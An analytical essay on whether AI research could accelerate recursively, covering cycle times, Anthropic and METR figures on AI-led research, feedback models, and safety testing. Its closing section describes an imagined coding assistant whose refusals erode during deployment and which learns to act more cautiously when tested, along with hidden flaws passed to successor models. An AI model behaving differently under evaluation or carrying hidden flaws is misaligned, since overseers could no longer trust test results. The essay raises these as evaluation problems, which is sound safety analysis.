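Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many cycles fit into two years. Adding the same modest amount in each cycle would then be enough for singular growth. If the nth cycle instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, …), the cycles still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so infinitely many can't fit into any finite period. If no cycle can take less than a week, at most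 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the curve can't become vertical however large the gains are.

This result still allows an explosion without ever-shorter cycles. With cycles of a fixed length, growth can be faster than any exponential if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last. For example, if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential without ever becoming singular. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than the singular kind. He also warns that research running ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. A forecaster should therefore say which of these she means by "explosive".

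Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can approach zero. A new generation of chip-making machines can take decades, a better method of pretraining takes months, and a change to a harness takes seconds. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out while the model stays the same. In the scenario he finds most plausible, growth accelerates as machines take over from people, settles at a fast exponential rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. He suggests governments could require laboratories to report their cycle times.

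### Whether continual learning would shorten the cycle

Continual learning could shorten part of the research cycle, because a model that updated its weights every night could use a lesson the next morning instead of waiting months for a successor. This matters most if Byrnes is right that models can't absorb deep new ideas from their notes. In that case, without continual learning, automated researchers might think much faster than people but acquire new skills only as fast as laboratories release new models.

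Most lessons would make no difference to the cycle, though. A tax rule learned overnight helps with tomorrow's tax questions but doesn't help anyone build a better model. Faster learning also wouldn't shorten some steps in the cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 120 days, with 90 spent on experiments, training and testing, and 30 spent waiting to put lessons into the next model. Removing the wait would let the laboratory complete about four cycles a year instead of three.

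Nightly updates also would not bring the cycle time to zero, because a system has to do some work and see the result before it can learn from it. Some research ideas take weeks of computing to test. Continual learning could therefore speed up growth without removing Ord's barrier to singular growth.

Measuring progress on one route also doesn't show how far the other has come. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is based on how long tasks take a person. Ord notes that even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack continual learning, because the test's tasks don't require it.

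### Laboratory figures on AI-led research

Most of the evidence on the research route concerns Anthropic. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

These figures come from Anthropic, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 types at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk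 of having AI judge AI-generated work.

Even an accurate share wouldn't measure how much faster research had become. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the laboratory would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

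In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which human researchers used mainly as an assistant.

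| Figure | Value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| Speed of benchmark progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's index |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Staff estimates in informal polls and interviews, reported by METR |

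The 1.9 figure is the best of these for a forecast, but it is only partly independent. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case. METR told readers they would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. To allow for such problems, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

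The difference between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to forecast from staff estimates. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if they are right, experiments and training runs can still hold up research, because they don't finish any sooner when staff work faster. The two figures also cover different periods, since the 12 is for the newest model in October and the 1.9 is for a whole year.

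This is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, though it isn't a matched comparison, because Anthropic's researchers, methods and budget also changed over the year. None of it is evidence about continual learning, since Anthropic could get the same acceleration from a series of frozen models.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The paper by the METR researchers and their colleagues goes further and estimates the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

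return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. If it is less than 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades.

The researchers put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining quantity, the productivity gain in AI research from each extra point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate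 that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

A figure of 9% gives a product of about 0.6, which is too low for the gains to sustain themselves. But in the model, each gain in algorithms still leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and so on, for a total of roughly two and a half times the original gain. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast as before without self-sustaining acceleration.

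The 15% threshold is also sensitive to its inputs. The paper lists estimates of yearly progress in algorithms as high as tenfold. If tenfold were right and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would instead raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the share is. Cunningham and colleagues describe their estimate as very rough and say the return appears to be rising. Whitfill and Cunningham add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

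In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will weaken the feedback and prevent runaway growth. As developers put more agents and computing power on a problem, more of the effort is lost or repeated, so he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. METR's investigation didn't find significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, which is some evidence against his view, although a bottleneck may not appear until research speeds up further.

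A graph of progress alone can't show whether recursive self-improvement is under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a number similar to a disease's reproduction number. An improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In this model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because researchers were already highly productive. The number can also pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates.

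The acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capability to improve algorithms from the "broad" capabilities that matter to the economy. AI might become very good at optimising code that a test can score while improving little at advising tenants. Some of these gains also have low limits. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI research can at most double that efficiency.

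Their model also allows for something like Patel's route. More capable AI produces more economic output, the extra activity generates data, and the data make AI more capable, even if algorithms don't improve. Whether this loop could sustain itself depends on how much output rises with capability and how much capability rises with data. The researchers found little direct evidence on the first relationship, and few estimates even of what laboratories spend on data. A forecaster therefore has rough numbers for the research route but almost none for the deployment route, so she should be less confident in her probability for the latter.

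### Safety testing

The two routes also create different problems for safety testers. On the deployment route, a test before release can't show how the model will change as it learns from its users. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, similarly notes that many methods for alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, assume a single base model that doesn't change.

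Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant. In tests before release, the assistant refuses to write malicious software. After release, some users push back on its refusals, including a few security professionals with good reasons and many frustrated developers who mean no harm. The assistant learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The original test results no longer describe its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

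Catastrophic forgetting makes this worse, because new learning can erase safe behaviour just as it can erase any other skill. Oxford Martin AIGI regards notes in a harness as much safer, because developers can delete a harmful one. They must find it first, though, and in the Hyperagents experiment a harmful instruction in the harness survived further rounds of clean tasks.

Patel proposes replacing the test before release with inspections every month or quarter, and he thinks setting fixed rules now would be a mistake. But if a model changes every day, a quarterly inspection examines about one version in ninety. Oxford Martin AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that testers approved, and testing it again whenever it exceeds the limit. This seems better than relying on a fixed schedule alone, because a system can change a great deal in a week or hardly at all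 in a year. Developers would still need a good measure of drift, and they would have to keep the tests out of the material the system learns from, or it could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

The research route makes testing harder because it produces more models to test, possibly with larger differences between them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's investigation of the company's research took 11 weeks, and a safety test of that length could still be running when the next model was ready.

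Testers may also run out of tasks that are hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A test before public release can also come too late. If the model has been doing research inside the company for months, it may already have written code or training data for its successor and passed on a hidden flaw. Testing for this route therefore has to begin before the model starts work on its successor.

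A regulator could use the forecaster's table to plan for both problems. The table puts the chance that testers will have to monitor systems that change during use at 50%, and the chance that they will have to examine successors built by an improving research process at 45%. A regulator who heard only that "self-learning AI" was 25% likely might prepare for neither, although the chance of needing at least one kind of testing is 70%.
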